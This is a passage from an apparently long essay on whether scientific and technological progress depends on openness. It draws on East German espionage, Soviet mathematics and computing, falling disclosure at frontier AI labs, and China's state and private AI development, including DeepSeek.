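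The productivity gap between West and East Germany in computers and electronics grew, although the Stasi collected far more information on this industry than on any other. West German productivity in the industry was about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and about 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage. In 1988 the Stasi delivered technology for a one-megabit memory chip to the Carl Zeiss company in Jena, which presented samples to East Germany's leader that September. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips since about 1986.

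A few very valuable items produced most of the benefit. Industries already close to the West German level gained the most, probably because they were better able to absorb and use what the Stasi sent them.

Espionage also seems to have displaced some domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, relative to their output. Glitz and Meyersson take this as a sign that East Germany stole technology instead of developing it. This result is less certain than the productivity result, because it is only borderline significant on their stricter statistical test and because a company has little reason to patent something it has stolen. But it is consistent with the Stasi's belief that its work had saved the country about 75 million marks in research spending. Cutting research may also make it harder for an industry to use the designs it steals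 later.

### What became visible after 1989

After communist rule ended, economists could see how good the hidden research had been. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 NBER summary of work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Their paper *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compared American mathematicians who worked on subjects in which Soviet mathematicians had specialised with those who did not.

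Americans in those subjects published less after the Soviet émigrés arrived. They were also less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total. The likely reason is that American universities had a limited number of jobs and journals had limited space. Second-rate mathematicians would not have displaced so many Americans, so the displacement is strong evidence that Soviet mathematics had reached the frontier despite its isolation.

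Soviet secrecy and isolation also slowed down foreign researchers, who missed useful Soviet results. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, found that after 1990, citations of earlier Soviet work rose most in the areas of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong. Research teams also grew more in those areas than elsewhere. In the published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), they explain that when a field's knowledge suddenly expands, each researcher can master a smaller share of it and has more reason to work with others.

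Abramitzky and Sin (2014), in *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, studied 800,000 translations and found that the number from Western into communist-bloc languages rose fourfold after communism collapsed, soon approaching Western levels. Translations between the bloc's own languages fell by two-thirds. The change was especially large in the social and applied sciences, and less complete in the former Soviet republics outside the Baltic. Readers had evidently wanted many more Western books than their governments allowed, although private publishers and new markets could also account for some of the increase. Translations are a better guide to what teachers, managers and ordinary engineers could read than to what physicists knew, since many physicists could read English journals.

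### Secrecy, planning and other causes

The Soviet government influenced every field but treated them differently. Comparing the fields helps separate the effects of political control from those of a bad economic system.

| Field | Could specialists criticise each other's work? | Did it need advanced industry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and learning theory | Largely yes | Hardly | At or near the frontier |
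| Genetics, 1948–64 | No | Hardly | Collapse of a strong field |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, inside a secret project | Yes, and it had first call on resources | Caught up within four years |
| Computers and chips | Partly, with strict secrecy between organisations | Yes, including mass production | Usually between three and more than ten years behind |

Soviet mathematics and genetics were both inexpensive to do and had talented people. The main difference was that mathematicians could tell each other when they were wrong. This comparison is good evidence that research needs free criticism among specialists, and it shows that such criticism can exist without political freedom.

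The main difference between Soviet mathematics and computing was that computing needed industry, so central planning explains more of the failure in computers than censorship does. The CIA listed the causes of the lag without estimating how much each contributed. Planners could not adjust quickly when a design changed, which left factories short of parts. Managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by taking risks on new products. Design institutes and factories worked separately, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a computer before a factory could build it. A country with a market economy can have censorship without any of these problems.

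Soviet organisations hid their work from each other, especially when it had military uses, so they often duplicated it without knowing. Officials also worried that widespread access to computers would weaken their control of information, so they restricted it. This was a version of Huntington's king's dilemma.

Military priority helped some projects at the expense of the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, the Pentagon in 1988 still judged the United States equal or superior in 25 of 31 major weapons systems, which implies that the Soviet Union led in the other six. The Soviet Union could concentrate its best people and parts on a few weapons, but not on an entire computer industry. Civilian users received few machines and poor support, and manufacturers learned little from these users.

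The effect of export controls is harder to assess. The United States barred sales of its most powerful computers to communist countries in 1974, and Weiss notes that Soviet engineers did not acquire a supercomputer design or build their own supercomputer in time. But the Soviet Union had fallen behind before 1974, and it also struggled with the factories and designs it did obtain. The controls probably widened a gap that had other causes.

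Soviet companies also lacked serious competitors, so a ministry could keep supplying a seven-year-old design that would soon have lost an American manufacturer its customers. Competition and foreign trade may matter more for making chips than political freedom. South Korea and Taiwan were under authoritarian rule in the early 1980s, when their companies began making advanced chips with technology licensed from American firms. These Asian companies could buy foreign equipment and had to satisfy foreign customers, which gave them help and pressure that Soviet factories lacked.

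### How far the Soviet case applies to AI

The Soviet experience with software is the least relevant to AI, because copying a model's weights takes almost no effort. Ryad programmers spent years adapting IBM's operating systems, whereas a laboratory with the right chips can run a downloaded model almost immediately. A laboratory that has to use unfamiliar domestic chips still starts with a complete model. Stealing an AI model today may therefore be more useful than stealing a chip design was in 1975.

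The lesson about hardware applies much better to AI. AI laboratories need huge numbers of advanced chips, and making them still takes experience that photographing a circuit can't provide. A state can steal a model quickly and still lack the computing power to train its successor.

The weights of a copied model also do not contain the training data, the failed experiments or the developers' reasons for choosing one method over another, just as a Texas Instruments chip did not come with instructions for manufacturing it. The East German results suggest that a strong laboratory would benefit most from a stolen model, because it could work out more of what was missing. A weak laboratory might use the model without learning how to improve it.

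Unlike Soviet ministries, China's AI companies compete with each other. A company whose rivals can download the same open-weight model has to improve on it to win customers. Access to foreign models is therefore less likely to displace domestic research than stolen technology was in East Germany, though it might still discourage companies from trying expensive new approaches.

The successes of Soviet learning theory are also less encouraging for a poor or isolated country than they look. Vapnik and Chervonenkis could do world-class work with a blackboard and a few good colleagues, but testing whether a new training method works on a frontier model usually requires a large computer, and the Soviet Union could never supply enough of those.

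## Whether frontier AI research still depends on open publication

The leading American AI laboratories have far more computing power than the Soviet Union ever had, but since about 2023 they have told outsiders much less about what they do with it. They are a useful test of whether frontier research requires open exchange, because they publish less while other freedoms have stayed much the same. Their staff can still criticise the government, travel and resign.

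### How rivals used the transformer

Google's 2017 transformer paper combined published ideas from Montreal, Beijing and Toronto, and Google's rivals soon built on it. Most earlier language models worked through a text one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, so developers can split the work among thousands of chips. The paper explained the design well enough for others to rebuild it, and Google also released code.

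OpenAI announced its first transformer language model, GPT, a year later. The "T" in ChatGPT still stands for transformer (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026), and Meta and DeepSeek also build on the design. At first OpenAI published its own work too. Its paper on GPT-3 (2020) gave the model's size and described the training data. Its report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the size, the compute and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety.

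Google patented parts of the transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anyone pays to use it. In a *Science* article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily, he said the paper that introduced the transformer had become a cautionary example. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes Google's later limits on publishing as an attempt to stop OpenAI and others from profiting from its published research again.

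Every company gains from what its rivals publish and may lose by publishing its own work. Each therefore has a reason to stop, even if all would be better off if everyone kept publishing. The scientists Merton described published to earn recognition, but a company earns money from customers, who mostly don't care whether it publishes.

### What has closed and what has not

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported new limits on publishing at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists there. The company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."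 DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

A six-month delay is short compared with the First World War, when German journals took about 500 days to reach Harvard. But AI moves faster than chemistry did, and the embargo applies only to papers that DeepMind eventually releases. Three former researchers also said the company was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Popper would have found this more worrying than secrecy about methods, because a secret method may still work well, but a company that hides bad results protects its mistakes from outside critics.

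Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's new research restrictions marked "the end of an era of openness" (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Disclosure has fallen at other companies too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they reveal about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier.

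Part of that fall may come from the scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) explains that the team revised its criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But Meta's score also fell from 60 to 31, and the company released no technical report on its Llama 4 model. The French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Some of what the index covers, such as energy use, has little to do with research, but the whole industry is also secretive about training data and training compute, which a competitor would need to know to repeat the work. IBM, which does not build frontier models, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly even though they give away their models' weights.

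Most AI start-ups publish little scientific research. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his colleagues looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been valued above a billion dollars by 2025. They counted a paper only if someone from the company had played a leading role in it. More than half of the companies had no such paper, as 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, and the top 5% received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received almost 40%, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had written five or more of the papers.

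These figures make the industry look more secretive than it is. Ioannidis's team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. The sample also excludes public companies such as Google and Meta. Many of the start-ups it includes probably sell products based on someone else's model and have little to publish. Chinese companies in the sample published more than American ones, according to the *Science* article.

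Papers at academic conferences, meanwhile, have become much more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that shared code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. The study estimates that other researchers could reproduce 64% of the experimental papers from 2024, up from 28% of those from 2014.

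They calculated these estimates from an earlier study's results, without repeating any experiments. That study reproduced 86% of papers with both code and open data and 33% of those with open data alone, and they applied these rates to each year's papers. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only open data, which gives 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. The estimate is very rough because the two rates come from just 22 papers, but the growth in shared code is large and clear.

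The conference figures and the transparency scores cover different work. The share of conference papers with an author from industry has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that what companies still submit may be essentially academic research, which they lose little by sharing. Bratton (2026) reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski is urging academics to publish more open research and stay out of the big technology companies. But few universities can afford to train a frontier model. The open literature is therefore growing very fast but now contains less about how to build the best models.

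### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

How much this matters depends on how much of a model's performance comes from methods a company could hide. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute with the standard formula of six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text.

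They then divided differences in performance into four parts:

- **Compute:** how much processing power the developer used in training.
- **Shared progress:** improvement over time, at a given level of compute, that developers in general achieved.
- **Company effects:** how much better one developer's models consistently did than their compute and release date would predict. This is the "secret sauce".
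- **Model-specific remainder:** everything else, such as specialisation, a lucky choice of settings or an experiment that failed.

Their equation uses the log-odds of the score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions a model gets right:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, which should raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

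Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds, equal to the gain from using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Almost all of that gain came by the middle period, with little or no further increase in the last. This pattern would be expected if companies had stopped sharing their best ideas, but the estimates are too imprecise to conclude with any confidence that they had.

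Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, and 47% is specific to individual models. Differences between companies account for most of the rest. Among models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%.

At the frontier, compute matters far more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to it. They compared the top models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared an early model that scored just above 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that did the same.

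| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% to 85% | 17% to 18% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
| Log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Log-odds from shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Log-odds from company effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Log-odds from the remainder | −1.3 | About 0 |

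Compute alone accounts for more than the entire improvement among the top models, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size, based on OpenAI's other models. For the small models, better methods made up for a huge cut in compute, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally.

Outsiders have had to guess how much compute went into the largest closed models, including GPT-4.5. When Mertens and colleagues leave those models out, the best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and shared progress contributes about half as much as compute to its lead over Llama 2. They also exclude reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering and now dominate the frontier. Adding ten early reasoning models to the sample made compute less important, but it was still the largest factor.

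The labels "shared progress" and "company effect" don't show whether a method was published. "Shared progress" means that developers in general improved over time, and they could have learned from papers, new colleagues or each other's products. A company effect can also come from published methods. The largest company effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, which needed only about a sixtieth as much compute as small developers to get the same score. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger one's outputs, and it published the method. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. The compute formula leaves out the compute used to train the larger models, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from that earlier training.

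We also can't tell from the study how a laboratory would do without any published research. Nearly all the models in it are transformers, and their developers could read published work on how to divide compute between model size and training text. More compute helps so much partly because developers already know how to use it.

The results suggest that a country that had missed all the shared progress in the study would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same scores. The compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, so a rich country with unrestricted access to chips could conceivably have made up the difference, but a country short of chips could not. On Guo and Xu's figures, China has about a fifth of America's AI computing power. Without the shared progress, it would in effect have had about 1/38 (1/5 × 1/7.5). This is only an illustration,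 since no one trains a model on a whole country's chips, but it suggests that openness matters most to countries with the least compute.

Publication looks less important for the companies at the top. The best score in the study rose from 30% to 85% while disclosure was falling, so these companies can evidently make rapid progress without seeing their rivals' latest methods. That progress might not last, as Kuo suggested of China's, if it relies on a decade of earlier published research. A radically new idea might also depend on the open literature in a way that larger training runs do not.

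### What moves between closed laboratories

Secretive companies still learn from each other by hiring each other's staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google to start a company, returned in a deal worth more than $2 billion, and moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Axios notes that researchers like him bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running very large experiments.

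Much of what researchers bring when they change employers is tacit knowledge that a paper would not have contained. They can also tell their new colleagues what failed, which journals seldom report. But anyone can read a paper, while hiring a researcher gives this knowledge to only one employer, usually one that can afford a very high salary. These moves therefore keep a few rich laboratories roughly level with each other and do much less for universities or companies in other countries.

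Secrecy may encourage people to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, says DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules, which may have made it less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. Current and former employees also mentioned low morale, better pay elsewhere and shares in rivals that had yet to go public, so it's hard to know how much the rules mattered.

Employment law partly determines whether staff can take their knowledge elsewhere. California's courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where courts enforced such agreements. An autocracy could adopt California's rule without allowing anyone to criticise the government.

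Know-how also spreads when employees of rival firms talk to each other. In 1987 the economist Eric von Hippel described how engineers at competing American steel mills routinely helped each other with production problems, expecting help in return. He thought this made sense for know-how that a competitor could work out at some expense, but not for secrets that gave a firm a large advantage. If AI researchers behave the same way, conversations at conferences and parties may spread many useful tricks but few of the most valuable ones. There is little systematic evidence on how much researchers at rival labs tell each other.

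People inside a large laboratory can share far more. Los Alamos, for example, was closed to outsiders but fairly open within. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where they could discuss the whole problem. A company with thousands of staff can similarly act as one of the connected communities in Yin and Wang's model, though its rivals then have to spend money rediscovering what it knows.

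AI companies do not always allow this much discussion. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1, its first reasoning model, had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before talking about it in the office. o1 was still a major advance, so research can evidently succeed despite some internal secrecy, at least when project members can talk freely to each other.

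### Whether one firm in an autocracy could do the same

An autocracy could supply much of this. A ruler has little to fear from engineers arguing about why a training run failed, and Soviet mathematicians and bomb physicists had similar arguments under a much harsher government than China's today. The firm would need a director who accepts bad news and officials who don't favour a particular theory of machine learning. Soviet genetics suffered when officials backed Lysenko's theories.

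Free movement is harder to guarantee, because the knowledge that makes researchers valuable to a company also makes them valuable to the state. China, for example, limits travel by AI specialists at DeepSeek and Alibaba. A government can keep such specialists in the country and still let them change jobs, which would preserve exchange between domestic laboratories but cut off much of what the specialists could learn abroad.

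Employees of an American company can also oppose its policies in public. DeepMind's staff have openly fought their employer over defence contracts, according to Fortune (2026). People who did the same in an autocracy could lose much more than their jobs. But Fortune lists the dispute among DeepMind's troubles, and there is no sign that it improved the company's models. The freedom to dissent would matter for research only if people who had learned not to criticise the army also became unwilling to speak up about a bad experiment.

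Free discussion inside a firm also does not protect it from a bad decision by its leaders. DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release deadlines in 2026, and three of the company's engineers told Fortune that it had failed to prioritize coding. Google had plenty of money, chips and talented staff, but OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. Researchers who disagree with their managers can leave and compete with them. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

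An autocracy that put all its chips and researchers into one national laboratory would lose this check, even if its scientists could talk freely. It could keep the check by letting several private companies compete and letting their staff start new ones, but it would then have to tolerate rich, independent founders and outspoken engineers.

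## China's state programmes, private laboratories and political control

The Chinese government has backed national laboratories and spent heavily on AI since 2017. It has also let private companies compete, and they have built most of the Chinese models that come closest to the American frontier. If they succeeded because officials left their researchers alone, China looks more like Lind's case of selective openness than an example of what central direction can achieve.

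### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

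The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". But it also called for "market-dominant" development, in which companies would choose the technical approach, and encouraged open-source sharing.

The research priorities ranged widely, from swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing to cooperation between people and machines, and natural-language understanding was only one aim among many. Google's researchers had published the transformer about a month earlier, and hardly anyone knew yet what it would lead to. This fits Polanyi's view that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful.

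Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recall in *Beyond DeepSeek* that when OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China despite the plan. The plan was not enough for China to build such a system first, but that is only weak evidence against planning, because Europe and Japan hadn't built one either.

### What the state laboratories produced

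The government also shifted research funding from ordinary grants to big laboratories that bring together universities, companies and computing power, according to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Such laboratories suit models that few universities could afford to train alone.

| Laboratory | Founded | Main backers | Contribution to large models |
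|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Laboratory | 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Helped build BaGuaLu, a very large model trained on a Chinese supercomputer |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Regional government | Helped build Huawei's PanGu-α and supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Science ministry, Beijing city | Wu Dao models, and GLM-130B with Tsinghua University and Zhipu |
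| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai city | InternLM open-weight models and the OpenCompass test suite |

The most famous result was Wu Dao 2.0, which BAAI unveiled in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and more than 100 scientists worked on it. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that the model surpassed the language models of Google and OpenAI.

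Ding and Xiao think people overhyped Wu Dao 2.0. It was a series of separate models for language, images and other tasks, although news reports had described a single system that could do everything. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders couldn't judge how good it was. The number of parameters was also misleading, because the model used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes any given input. Such a model can be much larger than GPT-3 without needing more compute.

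Private companies also competed to build larger models, and Alibaba announced one with 10 trillion parameters that October. The race died down after DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed that developers had been training their models on too little text. PanGu-α, an extreme example, had 207 billion parameters, but its developers stopped training it after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about one token for every five parameters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about 100 times as many. PanGu-α used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-3, and Ding and Xiao cite it as evidence that a shortage of compute limited some Chinese models.

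BAAI also had trouble with quality control. In April 2022 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, exposed plagiarism in a 200-page survey of large models that BAAI had organised. The survey had nearly 100 co-authors and more than ten plagiarised sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students, sometimes giving them as little as a week to write a section. Large, centrally organised projects can fail this way in any country, but a foreign critic found the plagiarism because BAAI had published the survey.

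The state laboratories' most valuable contribution may have been experienced people. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, led the development of Wu Dao, and according to Tsinghua University he and his team created Zhipu to develop its uses further. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is now one of China's best-known AI developers, but it wasn't simply a product of BAAI. In a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang said the company began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua research, before Wu Dao existed. The state provided Zhipu with a university, a large early project and most of its sales, but the company raised much of its capital privately, from Chinese companies and venture capitalists, according to Interconnects.

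PanGu-α is similarly linked to the private sector through Recurrent AI, a start-up that helped develop it. Yang Zhilin, who co-founded Recurrent AI, founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, in 2023. Working on an unimpressive model can teach researchers a lot about training large ones, though nobody has measured how much Moonshot or Zhipu gained from such work.

By 2025, state laboratories were a small part of the industry. China requires developers to register AI models before offering them to the public. Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records in *China's AI Landscape* and found that private companies had dominated both the development and the use of models since 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few universities were building general-purpose models, but most state bodies made specialised ones, such as Tongji University's model for civil engineers. The register doesn't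 measure quality and leaves out military and internal company projects, so it can't show how good the state's best work is. But the leading public models also come mainly from companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

State institutes may still be useful for exploring ideas that companies neglect. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, some of China's top state-funded institutes are trying to reach general intelligence by having AI learn from acting in real environments. If this works, it would be a good example of the radical new approach that can produce large jumps in Yin and Wang's model. So far, language models have advanced much faster.

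### Government investment funds

The state also invests in AI companies through funds that act partly like venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the money from 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion. Most of it passed through other funds, so they followed it through up to four layers of ownership to the companies that received it. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

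That is a huge sum, but it averages only about $19 million per firm, and the definition of an AI firm is very broad. Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million AI firms in China by searching company registrations for keywords that included "big data" and "automation". So much of the money probably went to companies that have never trained a large model.

At the time of investment, firms with private backing had produced about three times as much software as those with government backing. The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023. Beraja and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the view that corruption and bureaucratic bias simply waste state investment.

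But percentage growth favours firms that start small. If a government-backed firm starts with two products, growth of 500% takes it to 12. A privately backed firm that starts with six only has to double to match that. Privately backed firms did have more software in total at the end of the period. Counting products also reveals little about their quality, which matters far more at the frontier.

Private investors seem to pay attention to the government's choices. Among firms that received both government and private investment, the government invested first about 71% of the time. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software, which suggests that investors treated the government's choice as useful information. They may have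 learned that the firm was good, or that it was politically connected. Beraja and colleagues accept that connections and corruption could play a part, and they don't claim that the funds' returns justify the cost.

Government funds were spread more evenly across the country than private ones, and this helped firms in poorer provinces. Spreading money widely is sensible regional policy but a poor way to build a frontier model, which needs a lot of compute and talent in one organisation.

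Local governments also pay companies to register models. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and that Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for certain foundation models. Some cities hand out vouchers for computing time. These payments can help a start-up, but they encourage companies to register models of little value, because officials treat the number of local models as a sign of success.

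### DeepSeek

DeepSeek started without any of these funds. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the laboratory with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he ran that used computers to choose its trades. High-Flyer already had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the big technology firms was known to have.

In July 2024, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang gave an interview to the Chinese business publication Waves, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that people often described Chinese AI as a year or two behind America's, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and China would always be a follower unless that changed. He thought Chinese companies had become used to waiting for others to invent things, and that they had enough money but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise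 talented people.

Liang also estimated that Chinese developers, who were already short of chips, needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. The amount doubled because their model designs and training methods were less efficient, and doubled again because their models learned less from the same data.

Liang's answer was to redesign the model, while most Chinese companies were copying the design of Meta's Llama. When a transformer writes a long text, the computer has to store information about every earlier word, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method, called multi-head latent attention, compresses this information to 5–13% of its usual size. Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had been studying the development of attention methods. DeepSeek then formed a team around it and spent months getting it to work.

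He described an unusually free laboratory, where researchers chose their own problems, had no fixed departments, and could use the company's chips without asking for approval. Managers stepped in mainly to give promising ideas more people and equipment. Polanyi recommended something close to this for academic science, though he excluded industrial laboratories.

Liang also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its results, because rivals still needed time to reproduce the work and the company's real advantage was its team's know-how. Researchers also enjoy seeing others build on their ideas, so openness helped him to hire. This is Merton's argument about recognition, applied to a private company. Openness may suit a follower better than a leader, since DeepSeek had fewer secrets to lose than OpenAI and more to gain from attention.

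By 2026 DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors, and in late July someone leaked the minutes of a four-hour meeting between them and Liang. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told the investors that management tries to limit required tasks to at most half of employees' working time. Employees can spend the rest on research they choose, if compute is available, and they rarely work overtime. Liang said good ideas come from idle curiosity, which people lose under constant pressure.

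He named Bell Labs as an inspiration, though not an exact model. Bell Labs was the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and its scientists invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T's monopoly paid for research that might take decades to become useful, and High-Flyer's profits have similarly funded research at DeepSeek.

Almost everything outsiders know about working life at DeepSeek comes from Liang. His 2024 interview is on the record, but he was a founder describing his own company, and he wanted to attract researchers at the time. The 2026 account is even less reliable because it comes from leaked minutes of a meeting where he was trying to win over investors. ChinaTalk reports that he was so angry about the leak that he paused the funding round. This suggests that the minutes are genuine, but it doesn't show that he told the investors the truth.

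DeepSeek published its new attention method, so other researchers can check it, and *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) notes that many Chinese models now use it. An autocracy can clearly contain a laboratory that does original work on model design. It is less certain that the laboratory needed so much freedom to do it. ChinaTalk calls DeepSeek's culture rare in Chinese technology, yet Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far larger and have many commercial products to support, have also built excellent models.

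Liang did not mention censorship or the party as a reason for China's habit of imitation. A Chinese founder who criticised either in public would be taking a serious risk, so his silence isn't evidence that they were harmless.

### Surveillance contracts and innovation

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for Zhang's view that autocracy can help AI companies. It examines whether Chinese rulers and facial-recognition companies strengthen each other, using records of protests and other unrest, police purchases, and the software that companies registered with the government.

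Beraja and colleagues found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after an episode of unrest. But other factors, such as rapid growth, could lead to both more protests and bigger police budgets. To address this, they looked only at the unrest that weather could predict, because weather affects how likely people are to protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what software the police buy. The results were similar.

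The technology also seemed to curb protests. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other parts of the government made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to these places being richer or more modern.

Beraja and colleagues then followed companies after their first police contract in an area with above-average unrest. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. Companies that won police contracts also improved more than companies that won other government contracts in areas with similar unrest, so having the state as a customer doesn't fully explain the gain.

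One likely reason is that a company can reuse what it gets from the police. Software trained to find a face in a crowd can also help a shop recognise its customers. The contracts can also pay for research the company could not otherwise afford.

The study shows that an autocrat's fear of protest can encourage innovation, but Beraja and colleagues say the new products are generally small inventions that don't necessarily shift the technological frontier very far. They also couldn't tell whether the growth of facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. Companies with these contracts became more likely to export, but only 1% of them sold any AI products abroad between 2014 and 2021.

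The effect may not carry over to language models. Camera footage is of little use for training them, and the government's interests are different. Facial recognition helps the police and can't produce a political opinion. The government also has reason to want good language models, but it has reason to worry about them because millions of people might learn about Tiananmen Square from a chatbot.

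Surveillance contracts do not seem to have been an important route to better language models. SenseTime and Megvii, two companies known for computer vision, won such contracts, and MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* credits government support and global links for their rise. SenseTime has its own family of language models, but neither company leads the field. Among the leaders, DeepSeek came out of finance, Alibaba out of online shopping, and Zhipu out of a university. The comparison is not entirely fair to SenseTime and Megvii, because the United States put both on a trade blacklist in 2019, which made it harder for them to get American technology.

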